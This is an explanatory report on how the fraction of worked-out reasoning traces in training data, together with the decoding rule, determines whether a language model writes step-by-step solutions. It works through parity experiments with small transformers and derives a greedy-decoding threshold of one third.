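# How the share of worked-out reasoning in training data decides whether a language model reasons step by step under greedy decoding

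## Next-token prediction, greedy decoding and two kinds of training answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, and a vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of them. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token that stops the answer.

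Many language models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which tends to help on mathematical and logical problems. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Training data contain worked solutions, but also many answers given without any steps. How often a model writes out its steps depends on the mix of the two in its training data and, less obviously, on the decoding rule.

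### Why training copies frequencies

Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts a large body of existing text well. At each position, the training program computes the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 1/2 (in natural logarithms), and grows without limit as q approaches 0. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log losses add up to minus the logarithm of that product. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

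Suppose the training data contain the same question many times, with the answer "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, and nothing in the surrounding text tells the two cases apart. If the model gives "yes" the probability q, its average loss on this question is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is about 0.61. Splitting the probability evenly raises the loss to 0.69. Overconfidence raises it further, to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the true frequency.

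Not every penalty has this property. If the penalty were 1 − q instead of −log q, its average would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. The best model would then assign all its probability to "yes" and would not reflect the other 30% of the training answers.

A penalty is strictly proper if forecasting the true distribution, and no other, gives the lowest expected penalty. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where in 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting what they believed. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory, including the result that a strictly proper penalty, averaged over many contexts, is lowest only when the forecast is right for practically every context separately. Under log loss, the ideal model therefore matches how often each token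 follows each possible beginning, not just how often it appears overall.

That describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. Aboulalaâ points out that the loss surface of a large network is highly non-convex and that training is not guaranteed to find the lowest point. If a pattern in the data is too hard for the model to find, the best it can do is match the average frequency across the cases it can't tell apart.

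### Sampling and greedy decoding

Once a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the decoding rule determines which answer a reader sees. Sampling at temperature 1 draws the next token at random with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a strip of length one, on which each token covers a length equal to its probability. If the question is repeated a thousand times, about 700 answers are "yes" and 300 are "no", the same proportions as in the training data. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so all thousand answers are "yes".

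Temperature controls where decoding falls between these two behaviours. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, at T = 0.5 the 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16, and as T approaches zero the output becomes greedy.

The two rules also respond very differently to a change in the data. If the share of "no" rises from 30% to 49%, its share of sampled output rises by the same amount, but greedy decoding still never produces "no", even though the model gives it a probability of 49%. At 51%, greedy decoding produces "no" every time.

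Answers are usually several tokens long, and greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A there are three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and after B there is only one. Greedy decoding picks A and then the best continuation, a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sequence that begins with B has probability 0.4 but never appears. Sampling, by contrast, produces each sequence with exactly the probability the model gives it. When a model can answer in two formats, the format that greedy decoding produces therefore depends on which token is most probable at each position, rather than on a single comparison between the formats.

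### The two formats and the parity task

A long trace is an answer, in the training data or from the model, that includes intermediate steps before the result. A short answer gives the result without intermediate steps. The mixture weight p is the fraction of a task's training answers that are long traces.

Nobody knows p precisely for real text. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) therefore built artificial training data in which they could set p. For each example, a program draws a random input, flips a biased coin that comes up "long" with probability p, and writes the correct answer in the corresponding format. They argue that this is a reasonable simplification of web text, which may well contain correct worked solutions even to very hard tasks, but only rarely.

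Their main task is parity. The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of all of them: +1 if the number of −1s is even, and −1 if it is odd. A five-bit example, multiplied out from left to right, looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Running product | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The input has three −1s, so its parity is −1. The short answer is −1 followed by the end token. The long trace is the whole bottom row, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, followed by the end token. Its first entry copies the first input bit. In both formats the result is the last number before the end token, so the same check can grade both. A model that guesses the result is right half the time.

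### Why parity is hard to learn in one step

The short format requires the model to get from the input to the product in a single prediction. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a rule that uses 49 of the 50 bits does no better than one that ignores the input. This makes parity hard to learn by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making small changes to the parameters that lower the loss. Gradient descent works when a partly right rule scores slightly better than a wrong one, but for parity a partly right rule scores almost no better.

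*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) proves a version of this for algorithms that never see individual examples and can only query averages over the data, each returned with a small error. The target is the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. For any such query, the variance of the true answer across all possible subsets is at most $1/2^{n+2}$. With 50 bits, the standard deviation is at most 15 billionths. Nearly every subset therefore gives practically the same answer, and the algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find the right subset.

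*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) extends this argument to gradients, which are also averages over data. It bounds how much the gradient varies with the choice of target parity, and this variance shrinks like $1/2^d$ whatever the architecture. In the paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any of the parities, did no visibly better than guessing at input lengths of around 30 bits.

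These results concern parity over an unknown subset of the bits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset. Tsilivis and colleagues always use all d bits, so the results don't directly apply to their task. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) partly close this gap in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They prove that for any fixed parity over sufficiently many bits, including the parity of all of them, gradient descent with a little added noise makes no real progress unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and ordinary random starting weights.

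The theorem explains the trend better than it explains any particular failure. For k bits and T steps, its allowance for exceptions includes the term $(T+2)e^{-k/18}$, which at 50 bits passes 1 by the fifteenth step, so at that size the theorem rules out almost nothing. It also concerns a simpler network and a simpler loss than those of a language model. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) similarly describes the 2017 result as strong support for the view that gradient descent cannot learn random parities, but not proof, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on random inputs. Shoshani and Shamir add that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity by gradient descent. The claim that ordinary networks need exponentially many examples is therefore unproven, but well supported by theorems about simpler cases and repeated failures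 in experiments.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can recover the subset exactly from a number of examples proportional to d. Gradient training needs exponentially many steps because it extracts so little information from each example. When every step uses fresh data, as in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, it also needs exponentially many examples.

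The model is also large enough to compute parity. Shoshani and Shamir give a network with d + 1 hidden units that computes the parity of d bits without error. Tsilivis and colleagues note that a shallow transformer can do it too (most current language models are transformers). One layer adds up the bits with equal weights, and a small network after it converts the sum into "even" or "odd". Training nevertheless fails to find suitable parameters with any reasonable number of examples.

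### Why parity is easy with the steps shown

With long traces in the data, the problem splits into smaller ones. Each running product is the previous one times one more input bit, so at each position the model only has to learn which of the d input bits to multiply by the previous token. For 50 bits, that means choosing among 50 candidates, while a model trained only on the result has to choose among $2^{50}$ possible subsets, about a million billion.

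*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gives the general reason. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner sees an input and a final label but not the computation between them. In next-token prediction, every token of a trace is a label for the tokens before it and an input for the tokens after it. Malach proved that with suitable traces, even linear predictors, which are among the weakest models in machine learning, can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently. For parity, the number of intermediate tokens needs to grow only in proportion to log d. If the trace skips steps, so that each remaining step combines k bits at once, it becomes about k times shorter, but the effort of learning a step by gradient-type methods grows exponentially with k.

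*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training data for models that apply one fixed rule T times in a row. A learner given only final answers can need a number of examples proportional to T, while a learner given the traces needs at most on the order of log T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) has since removed the dependence on T for learning from traces, even when the entire trace must be correct. Joshi and colleagues' result about computation is more relevant to parity. They show that if the single-step rule can be fitted to data efficiently, then learning from traces can also be done efficiently, but learning from final answers alone can still be intractable.

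All of these guarantees assume that every training answer is a trace produced by one deterministic rule. A mixture breaks this assumption because the same input is sometimes followed by a trace and sometimes by a bare result. The log loss then pushes the model to give each format a probability equal to its share of the data. Tsilivis and colleagues call this outcome length calibration, meaning that a sampled model produces long traces about as often as its training data did, and they attribute it to the loss being proper. A model with p = 0.25 that has learned the steps should therefore write a correct trace in about a quarter of its samples. Under greedy decoding, traces appear in the transformer experiments once p reaches about one third, although a simple majority count would suggest a threshold of one half.

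## Transformers trained from scratch on parity

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on parity data with known values of p, and measured how often the models were right and how long their answers were. They posted the work in October 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Design of the experiments

The models start from random weights and are never trained on text. Their only output tokens are +1, −1 and the end token. They use the architectures of two published language models, GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and Mistral 7B (Mistral AI, 2023), at a small fraction of the size. The main model is a four-layer GPT-2 that represents each token with 128 numbers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The layers have about 0.8 million parameters, compared with 124 million in total for the smallest GPT-2 that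 OpenAI released.

Each training step uses 256 new examples, and the log loss is computed only on the answer, because no model could predict random input bits. After 50,000 steps the model has seen 12.8 million examples. Since there are about 10^15 possible 50-bit inputs, practically none comes up twice, and a model can't succeed by memorising answers.

The trace directly follows the input, so with 50 bits, the input bit needed for the next running product is always 49 places before the latest token. The model has to learn this one pattern and can then use it at every step.

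The models answered 2,560 newly drawn test inputs, both greedily and by sampling at temperature 1. A short answer has length 1 and a full trace has length d. Each setting ran three times with different random seeds.

The main training curves are for d = 50, with p at 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.75. To find the threshold, Tsilivis and colleagues used d = 25 and fourteen values of p from 0 to 1, five of them between 0.3 and 0.35. They scored each run by its average greedy accuracy over the last five checkpoints (saved copies of the model), then took the median of the three runs.

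### Results under greedy decoding

With p = 0.75, the 50-bit model soon writes long traces and gets the parity right every time until training ends. With p = 0.25 or less, its greedy answers are short and no better than chance, even after all 12.8 million examples. At p = 0.25, those examples include about 9.6 million correct short answers and 3.2 million long traces.

In the 25-bit runs, greedy output switches from short to long at around p = 1/3. At p = 0.4, for example, it is long even though 60% of the training answers are short.

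The experiments locate the threshold only approximately, even though the tested values of p are closely spaced. When discussing their later multiplication runs, Tsilivis and colleagues mention that greedy behaviour was also unstable in the parity experiments when p was close to the threshold. This is expected, because two possible next tokens have almost the same probability there, and a slight change in the parameters can switch the greedy output from one format to the other. Averaging over checkpoints and taking medians smooths out these switches. The runs support a threshold of around one third, and the exact fraction comes from a proof about a simpler model.

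### Results under sampling

When sampled at temperature 1, the same models write long traces with probability p, whether p is above or below the threshold. This property is called length calibration. Their accuracy at the end of training is (1 + p)/2 for every p shown, including values where greedy decoding does no better than chance.

The formula follows from treating the two formats separately. With probability p the sampled answer is a long trace, which is right. With probability 1 − p it is a short answer, which is right half the time. The overall accuracy is therefore

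$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

For p = 0.25, the long traces contribute 25 percentage points and the short answers contribute half of the remaining 75, or 37.5, for a total of 62.5%. The table gives the corresponding values for all four 50-bit settings.

| p | Long traces seen in training | Long answers when sampled | Accuracy when sampled | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
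|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 million | 5% | 52.5% | about 50% |
| 0.10 | 1.28 million | 10% | 55% | about 50% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 million | 25% | 62.5% | about 50% |
| 0.75 | 9.6 million | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

Sampling is 12.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding at p = 0.25 and 12.5 points less accurate at p = 0.75, where a quarter of the sampled answers are still short guesses. Around the threshold, between p = 0.32 and p = 0.34, the formula predicts that sampled accuracy rises from 66% to 67%, while greedy accuracy should rise from 50% to 100%, apart from the instability just described.

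### A skill that greedy decoding hides

Length calibration alone wouldn't prove that the model can compute parity. A model could match the training lengths by writing 50 random signs in a quarter of its answers and still be right only half the time. An accuracy of 62.5% wouldn't prove it either, since it could come from short answers being somewhat better than chance.

The measurements are much more convincing together. At p = 0.25, the greedy answers are short and right half the time. If sampled short answers do no better, then the three quarters of sampled answers that are short contribute 37.5 points of the 62.5% sampling accuracy. The other 25 points must come from the quarter that are long, so practically all of those are right. That is hard to achieve in a 50-step calculation, because one wrong sign flips every product after it. With even a 1% chance of error at each step, the final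 result would be right only about 68% of the time.

For p = 0.05, accuracy is weaker evidence, because the formula gives 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the standard error with 2,560 test questions is about one percentage point. Answer length is clearer evidence. A calibrated model should write about 128 long answers to those questions, while a model that had learned only the short format would write none.

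Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two formats in parallel. Sampled accuracy starts near 50%, then jumps to (1 + p)/2 once the model has learned the traces, which they say takes only a few training iterations. The timing of this jump probably depends on p. At p = 0.05, a batch contains only about 13 long traces. Reinforcement learning did not work reliably when it started from the model at step 20,000, but it worked more often when it started from step 50,000.

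At p = 0.25, the model has learned to compute the parity of 50 bits, but under greedy decoding it scores the same as a model that has learned nothing. Further training on the same data is unlikely to fix this in a reasonable time, because the model already produces the two formats in the same proportions as the data and the short answers remain too hard to learn.

Sampling could recover the skill without changing any parameters. In ten samples at p = 0.25, the chance of at least one long trace is 94%, and the last number of a long trace is the parity. Someone who saw only the final numbers could still find the answer by majority vote, because the short guesses should split about evenly between +1 and −1 on any given input, while the long traces all agree. With 101 samples, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

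### Other architectures and model sizes

Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether the failure was specific to one model size or architecture by varying the depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), the width (128 or 256 numbers per token), the number of attention heads (4 or 32) and the architecture (GPT-2 or Mistral). None of the 24 combinations generalised consistently from next-token training alone.

Training was less stable with Mistral than with GPT-2. This may have more to do with tuning than with the architecture, since all the parity runs used the same learning rate. The main difference between the two models is that GPT-2 gives each position in the sequence its own code, while Mistral encodes the distance between tokens. Mistral's encoding would seem to suit this task, because the input bit for the next step is always the same distance back.

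All 24 combinations used d = 50 and p = 0.25. They are good evidence that greedy decoding fails below the threshold across a range of small transformers, but they provide little evidence on whether the threshold stays at one third. An architecture with a threshold of p = 0.4 would also have failed at p = 0.25. The scan over fourteen values of p used only the four-layer GPT-2 with 25 bits.

Experiments also suggest that small transformers have enough capacity to compute parity without written steps. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), they learned to do this in 15 of 18 runs when training supplied the running results as additional targets. In the same experiments, models that had learned to write out the steps fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps, so learning the written procedure had not taught them to compute parity without it. Similarly, the mixture-trained models produce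 correct traces but random short answers with the same parameters.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive a similar contrast mathematically. They bound the error on new inputs for a model that fits its training data with a "flat" solution, one where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. For the parity of all the bits, their bound grows linearly with the number of bits if the model writes out the steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and it assumes an idealised learner that finds a sufficiently flat solution. It therefore supports the claim that writing out the steps makes parity easy, but it doesn't prove that answering directly is hard, because the actual error could be far below the limit.

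### When the direct answer becomes learnable

Transformers do learn the short format when there are few enough bits. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the same four-layer GPT-2 on 11 and 12 bits with p = 0.25, for up to 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million examples. In some runs, the greedy answers eventually became correct while remaining short. At 12 bits, this happened in only one of three runs, where a run counted as successful if its test accuracy was above 95%.

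In these runs, greedy accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect while the greedy format stayed the same. Short output alone therefore doesn't show that a model can't solve the task. At 50 bits, short answers are random guesses because the model has learned to answer correctly in only one of the two formats. Once it has learned both, the formula (1 + p)/2 no longer applies, because sampled short answers are also correct.

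Tsilivis and colleagues take these runs as evidence that the failure at 50 bits comes from too few examples and not from too small a model. Memorisation complicates that reading, because at 11 or 12 bits the model could have stored a table of answers without finding a general rule, and tests on inputs of the same length could not distinguish the two. Eleven bits allow only 2,048 different inputs, fewer than the 2,560 questions in a test. Over 100,000 steps, each input appears about 12,500 times, about 9,400 of them with the short answer. At 12 bits there are 4,096 inputs, and each appears about 6,250 times. In the 25-bit runs, a given input appears only 0.4 times on average, which leaves little to memorise.

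The models were slow to learn the short format. At 12 bits, two of the three had seen every possible question thousands of times with its correct short answer and still had not learned the task. Even if each extra bit only doubled the number of examples needed, 50 bits would take about 275 billion times as many as 12 bits.

### Limits of the setup

Parity is an extreme case because long traces are easy to learn and short answers are practically impossible to learn. On most tasks a model can learn something from short answers too. If a model produces a long trace with probability p, and its long traces are right with probability a and its short answers with probability b, its sampled accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b, and the skill that greedy decoding hides is a − b. For 50-bit parity that difference is 0.5, the largest possible when a guess is right half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues also acknowledge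 that parity is computationally shallow, while many of the problems people now train reasoning models to solve seem to need long sequences of dependent operations.

Each input in these data has exactly one possible trace, which is correct and runs from left to right. Human solutions to the same problem differ in wording, order and detail. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers to compute the parity of a hidden set of k bits, using either traces that all followed one fixed order or traces that followed the k! possible orders equally often. Training succeeded in fewer iterations with a single order. Uniformity may therefore partly explain how quickly the models of Tsilivis and colleagues learned the long format.

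The prompt also gives no hint of the format to come, because it contains only the input bits and the coin toss that decides the format is independent of them. Real text contains many such hints. A worked example in a textbook looks different from the answer key at the back, and a question may include an instruction to show all steps. If these cues always matched the format, even a model trained with p = 0.05 could write long traces under greedy decoding after the cue for them, because every training answer after that cue was long. Greedy decoding depends on the share of long traces among answers to prompts that the model can't tell apart, which can be very different from their share in the training data as a whole.

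Both formats begin with +1 or −1, and no special marker or introductory phrase sets the long trace apart. Only the second token determines the format, since it is either another number or the end token.

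## Why the threshold is one third, and when it is not

In parity, greedy decoding switches to long traces at p = 1/3, before they become the majority of the training answers at p = 0.5. It switches earlier because half of the short answers differ from the traces in their first token and drop out of the comparison. Tsilivis and colleagues derive this threshold in an appendix, mostly by counting.

### Counting answers at the first two tokens

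Of 1,000 training answers with p = 0.25, 250 are long traces that begin with a copy of the first input bit, $x_1$. The other 750 are short answers that begin with the parity, which equals $x_1$ when the product of the other bits is +1 and $-x_1$ when it is −1. Each case covers half of the inputs, so about 375 short answers begin with $x_1$ and 375 with $-x_1$.

A model that can't compute parity can't separate these two groups of inputs, so the best it can do is match the average. It gives $x_1$ a probability of 0.625 as the first token. In general,

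$$P(\text{first token} = x_1) = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

This is above one half for every p above zero, so greedy decoding always starts by copying the first bit, however rare the long traces are.

Of the 625 answers that begin with $x_1$, 250 continue with the next running product and 375 stop. After $x_1$, a calibrated model continues with probability 0.40 and stops with probability 0.60. The general formulas are

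$$P(\text{continue} \mid x_1) = \frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop} \mid x_1) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

The model is more likely to continue than to stop when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. At p = 0.40, for example, 400 long traces and 300 short answers begin with $x_1$, so the model continues with probability 0.57 and stops with probability 0.43.

| p | First token is $x_1$ | Continue after $x_1$ | Stop after $x_1$ | Greedy output |
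|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.90 | short |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 | short |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 | short |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 | long |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.14 | long |

If a sampled answer begins with $-x_1$ instead, it always stops there, because no long trace begins that way. At p = 0.25, long traces therefore make up 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.25 of the sampled answers. This share equals p, so length calibration holds again.

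Below the threshold, a model under greedy decoding copies the first input bit and then outputs the end token. This answer is right on half of the inputs, like a random guess, but it is always the same for a given input.

The calculation assumes that the model has learned the second step of the trace. Suppose it has learned to copy $x_1$ but can't yet predict $x_1x_2$. It then splits the probability of continuing evenly between +1 and −1, giving each p/(1 + p). The end token has probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is higher than either when p is below one half. A transformer trained at p = 0.40 should therefore give short greedy answers at first and switch to long ones when it learns the second step.

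### Why no other combination of bits helps

A model that lacks the parity of all d bits could still use any other combination of them. Lemma 1 of the paper proves that none of these combinations improves its prediction of the first token.

Any function of d bits can be written as a weighted sum of $2^d$ products, one for each subset of the bits. The lemma is about logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum s into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The features are all of these products except the product of all d bits, so with 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ of them. The lemma shows that the best fit gives $x_1$ the weight ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)), which is 0.51 at p = 0.25, and gives every other feature a weight of zero. The resulting probability of $x_1$ is (1 + p)/2.

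The proof starts from the true probability that the first token is +1, which is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p}{2}\,x_1 + \frac{1-p}{2}\,x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

At the minimum of the log loss, the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature the model can use, since otherwise changing a correlated feature's weight would lower the loss. If the model predicts only the first two terms, its error is a multiple of the full product. Over random bits, the full product is uncorrelated with every smaller product, so the condition holds. The loss is strictly convex in the weights, so this is the only minimum.

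Lemma 1 doesn't cover the second token. After $x_1$, the best prediction depends on whether the parity equals $x_1$, which depends on the product of the other d − 1 bits. The lemma's model has that product among its features. If the model used this product to predict the second token, it would continue whenever $x_1$ was the wrong answer, and so get every parity right under greedy decoding. The threshold of one third therefore also requires that the model can't compute the parity of d − 1 bits. For 50 bits this is hardly an extra assumption, because the parity of 49 bits is about as hard to learn as the parity of 50.

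Tsilivis and colleagues expect transformers to have the same threshold because any reasonable architecture would need exponentially many training steps to form a parity feature. This assumes that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, which is well supported but unproven for transformers. In the runs with 25 bits, the measured switch occurred near one third, as the argument predicts.

### The proof for a linear model

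Theorem 1 of the paper covers the whole process, from training to greedy output, for a much simpler model from Malach that replaces the network with a separate linear predictor for each output position. A chain of these predictors can compute more than a single one, which can't compute even the parity of two bits, because the decoding rule rounds each predictor's output to a definite token before the next predictor uses it, and this rounding is non-linear.

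Tsilivis and colleagues give the first predictor only the d input bits. Later predictors also receive the tokens written so far and the product of the latest token with each input bit. The next running product is one of those products, so a predictor can learn a step of the trace just by putting its weight on the right feature. At the second position, one predictor predicts whether the answer stops, and another predicts +1 or −1 if it continues. No predictor has the full parity as a feature, so the model can never learn the short answers.

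Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly drawn example, on the log loss plus a small penalty on large weights. The theorem assumes that p lies between 0 and 3/4. (The upper limit is arbitrary, but it has to exceed one half for a later result about reinforcement learning.) With high probability, after a number of steps that grows polynomially with d, 1/p and the inverse of the permitted error, two things hold for every input:

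- When sampled, the model writes the correct long trace with probability close to p and the correct short answer with probability close to (1 − p)/2.
- Under greedy decoding, it writes $x_1$ and stops if p is below 1/3, and writes the full correct trace if p is above 1/3.

The proof treats each position as a separate logistic regression. The penalty on large weights makes each loss strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. A model with nearly the lowest loss must therefore have nearly the best weights. A standard theorem guarantees that stochastic gradient descent gets close to the lowest loss, and we can calculate the best weights by hand.

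At the first position, the best weights are the ones in Lemma 1, apart from a small shift caused by the penalty. For the decision to stop after $x_1$, the weighted sum is close to

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{2p}.$$

The model stops if the value is positive and continues if it is negative. The value is 0.41 at p = 0.25 and −0.29 at p = 0.40, and it crosses zero at exactly 1/3. At every later position, nearly all the weight goes to the one feature that equals the next running product. The proof then adds up the small chances of failure at all positions. It also checks that the sample contains enough long traces. Only these train the later positions, so the number of training steps depends on 1/p.

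Greedy decoding depends only on the sign of each sum, but the sum for the stopping decision approaches zero as p approaches 1/3. The proof can therefore tolerate less and less error, and the required number of steps grows without limit. At exactly 1/3, the theorem guarantees nothing about greedy output, although its formula groups that value with the long traces. Tsilivis and colleagues link this to the difficulty they had training transformers near the threshold.

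The theorem describes how training time grows but doesn't predict actual training times. One term in the number of steps is proportional to $d^9$. For 50 bits, $d^9$ is about 2 × $10^{15}$, which is more than the number of possible inputs, while the transformers learned the traces from at most 12.8 million examples. The theorem also has a small gap, because its statement includes d = 2 but its argument needs at least three bits. With two bits, the product of the "other" bits is just the second input bit, which the model can see.

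### How temperature turns a gradual change into a step

The probabilities above also determine what happens between sampling at temperature 1 and greedy decoding. At temperature T, the probability of a long trace is the probability of starting with $x_1$ times the probability of continuing, after the temperature has adjusted both:

$$\frac{(1+p)^{1/T}}{(1+p)^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}} \times \frac{(2p)^{1/T}}{(2p)^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

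| Temperature | Long answers, p = 0.25 | Long answers, p = 1/3 | Long answers, p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 47% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 50% | 95% |
| near 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

At p = 0.25, halving the temperature barely changes the share of long answers, because two effects nearly cancel. The probability of starting with $x_1$ rises from 0.63 to 0.74, while the probability of continuing falls from 0.40 to 0.31. At lower temperatures, the first probability can't rise much further, but the second keeps falling towards zero.

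Lowering the temperature also narrows the range of p over which the change from short to long happens. At temperature 0.1, the probability of continuing after $x_1$ rises from 10% to 90% between p = 0.29 and p = 0.38. At temperature 0.01, it does so between p = 0.328 and p = 0.338. In an experiment this would look like a sudden jump, even though the underlying model changes only slightly over that range.

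Temperature therefore affects how easily sampling can reveal a hidden skill. At p = 0.25, the chance that ten samples contain at least one long trace falls from 94% at temperature 1 to 16% at temperature 0.1. An experimenter sampling at the lower temperature could easily conclude that the model had never learned the steps.

### A formula for other tasks

The threshold is one third because parity has two possible short answers, and other tasks should have other thresholds. The general formula below is this report's own calculation, not a result from Tsilivis and colleagues.

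Suppose that long traces and short answers begin with different tokens, so that the first token settles the format. Let q be the share of long traces that begin with their most common opening token, and r the share of short answers that begin with theirs. For a calibrated model, the most probable long opening has probability pq and the most probable short opening has probability (1 − p)r. Greedy decoding produces a long trace when pq is larger, so

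$$p > \frac{r}{q+r}.$$

These shares are the model's predictions for the given input. If the model can't work out the answer directly, it spreads the probability of a short answer over several guesses, which makes r small.

| Long traces begin with | Short answers begin with | q | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a predictable token | one of two equally likely guesses | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| a predictable token | one of ten equally likely guesses | 1 | 0.1 | 1/11, or 0.09 |
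| a predictable token | a fixed marker | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| varied tokens, the most common in 20% of traces | a fixed marker | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 |

With ten possible guesses, such as the ten digits, greedy decoding produces long traces even if only 10% of the training answers contain them. The other 90% are short answers split among the ten digits, so each digit gets only 9% of the probability, just less than the 10% for the opening of the trace.

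A fixed marker, such as the word "Answer", removes this advantage. Every short answer then begins with the same token, so the format is settled before the model has to predict the result. The threshold rises to one half even if the model has no information about the result. Tsilivis and colleagues used such a marker in their multiplication data, where the threshold was close to 0.5.

When the long traces also vary in how they begin, their probability is split among several openings, and greedy decoding compares each one with the marker separately. For example, worked solutions might begin with "First", "Let", "We" and many other words, with the most common opening appearing in only 20% of them. If four fifths of the training answers show their steps (p = 0.8), that opening has a probability of only 0.16, against 0.20 for the marker, so greedy decoding gives the short answer.

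The two formats may also share their first few tokens. In that case, the same comparison applies at the first token where they differ, with q as the share of long traces that have followed the greedy path up to and including that token, and r as the same share for short answers. In parity, the formats first differ at the second token. Every long trace has followed the path, so q = 1, but only half of the short answers began with $x_1$, so r = 0.5 and the threshold is again one third.

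The formula assumes a calibrated model, and p is again the share of long traces among answers to prompts that the model can't tell apart. The formula covers only the choice of format, so a model above the threshold may still make mistakes in its long traces.

### When the model learns the direct answer

If a model does learn to compute parity in one step, the threshold rises to one half. For half of the inputs, the parity equals $x_1$, so both formats begin with the same token. That token rules out no short answers, so the model then continues with probability p and stops with probability 1 − p. For the other half, the parity is $-x_1$, so the formats differ in their first token. The model gives the long format's first token probability p and the short format's 1 − p. In both cases, greedy output is long only if p is above one half.

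For p between 1/3 and 1/2, this predicts that greedy output changes format twice during a long enough training run. It should become long when the model learns the steps and short again once the model can compute the parity directly, and the answers should be correct in both periods. Nobody seems to have tested this. The small-input runs in which the transformers learned the short format used p = 0.25, which is below both thresholds, and their greedy answers stayed short.

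On tasks where a model can partly learn the direct answer, further training could make greedy answers worse. Suppose a result is one of ten digits, long traces begin with a distinct token and are always right, and p = 0.3. While the model can only guess the digit, its most probable short answer has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The first token of a long trace has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding writes the trace and is always right. Suppose the model later learns to predict the digit directly with 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time. The short answer now has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so greedy decoding chooses it instead. Greedy accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, although the model has become better at predicting its training data. Like the general formula, this is a calculation and not an experimental result.

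### Why long traces are not penalised for their length

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of bits. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, never whole sequences, so whether a trace has 5 tokens or 50, its next token has to be more probable than the short answer's only at the second token. After that there is no alternative to the trace, because no short answer is that long.

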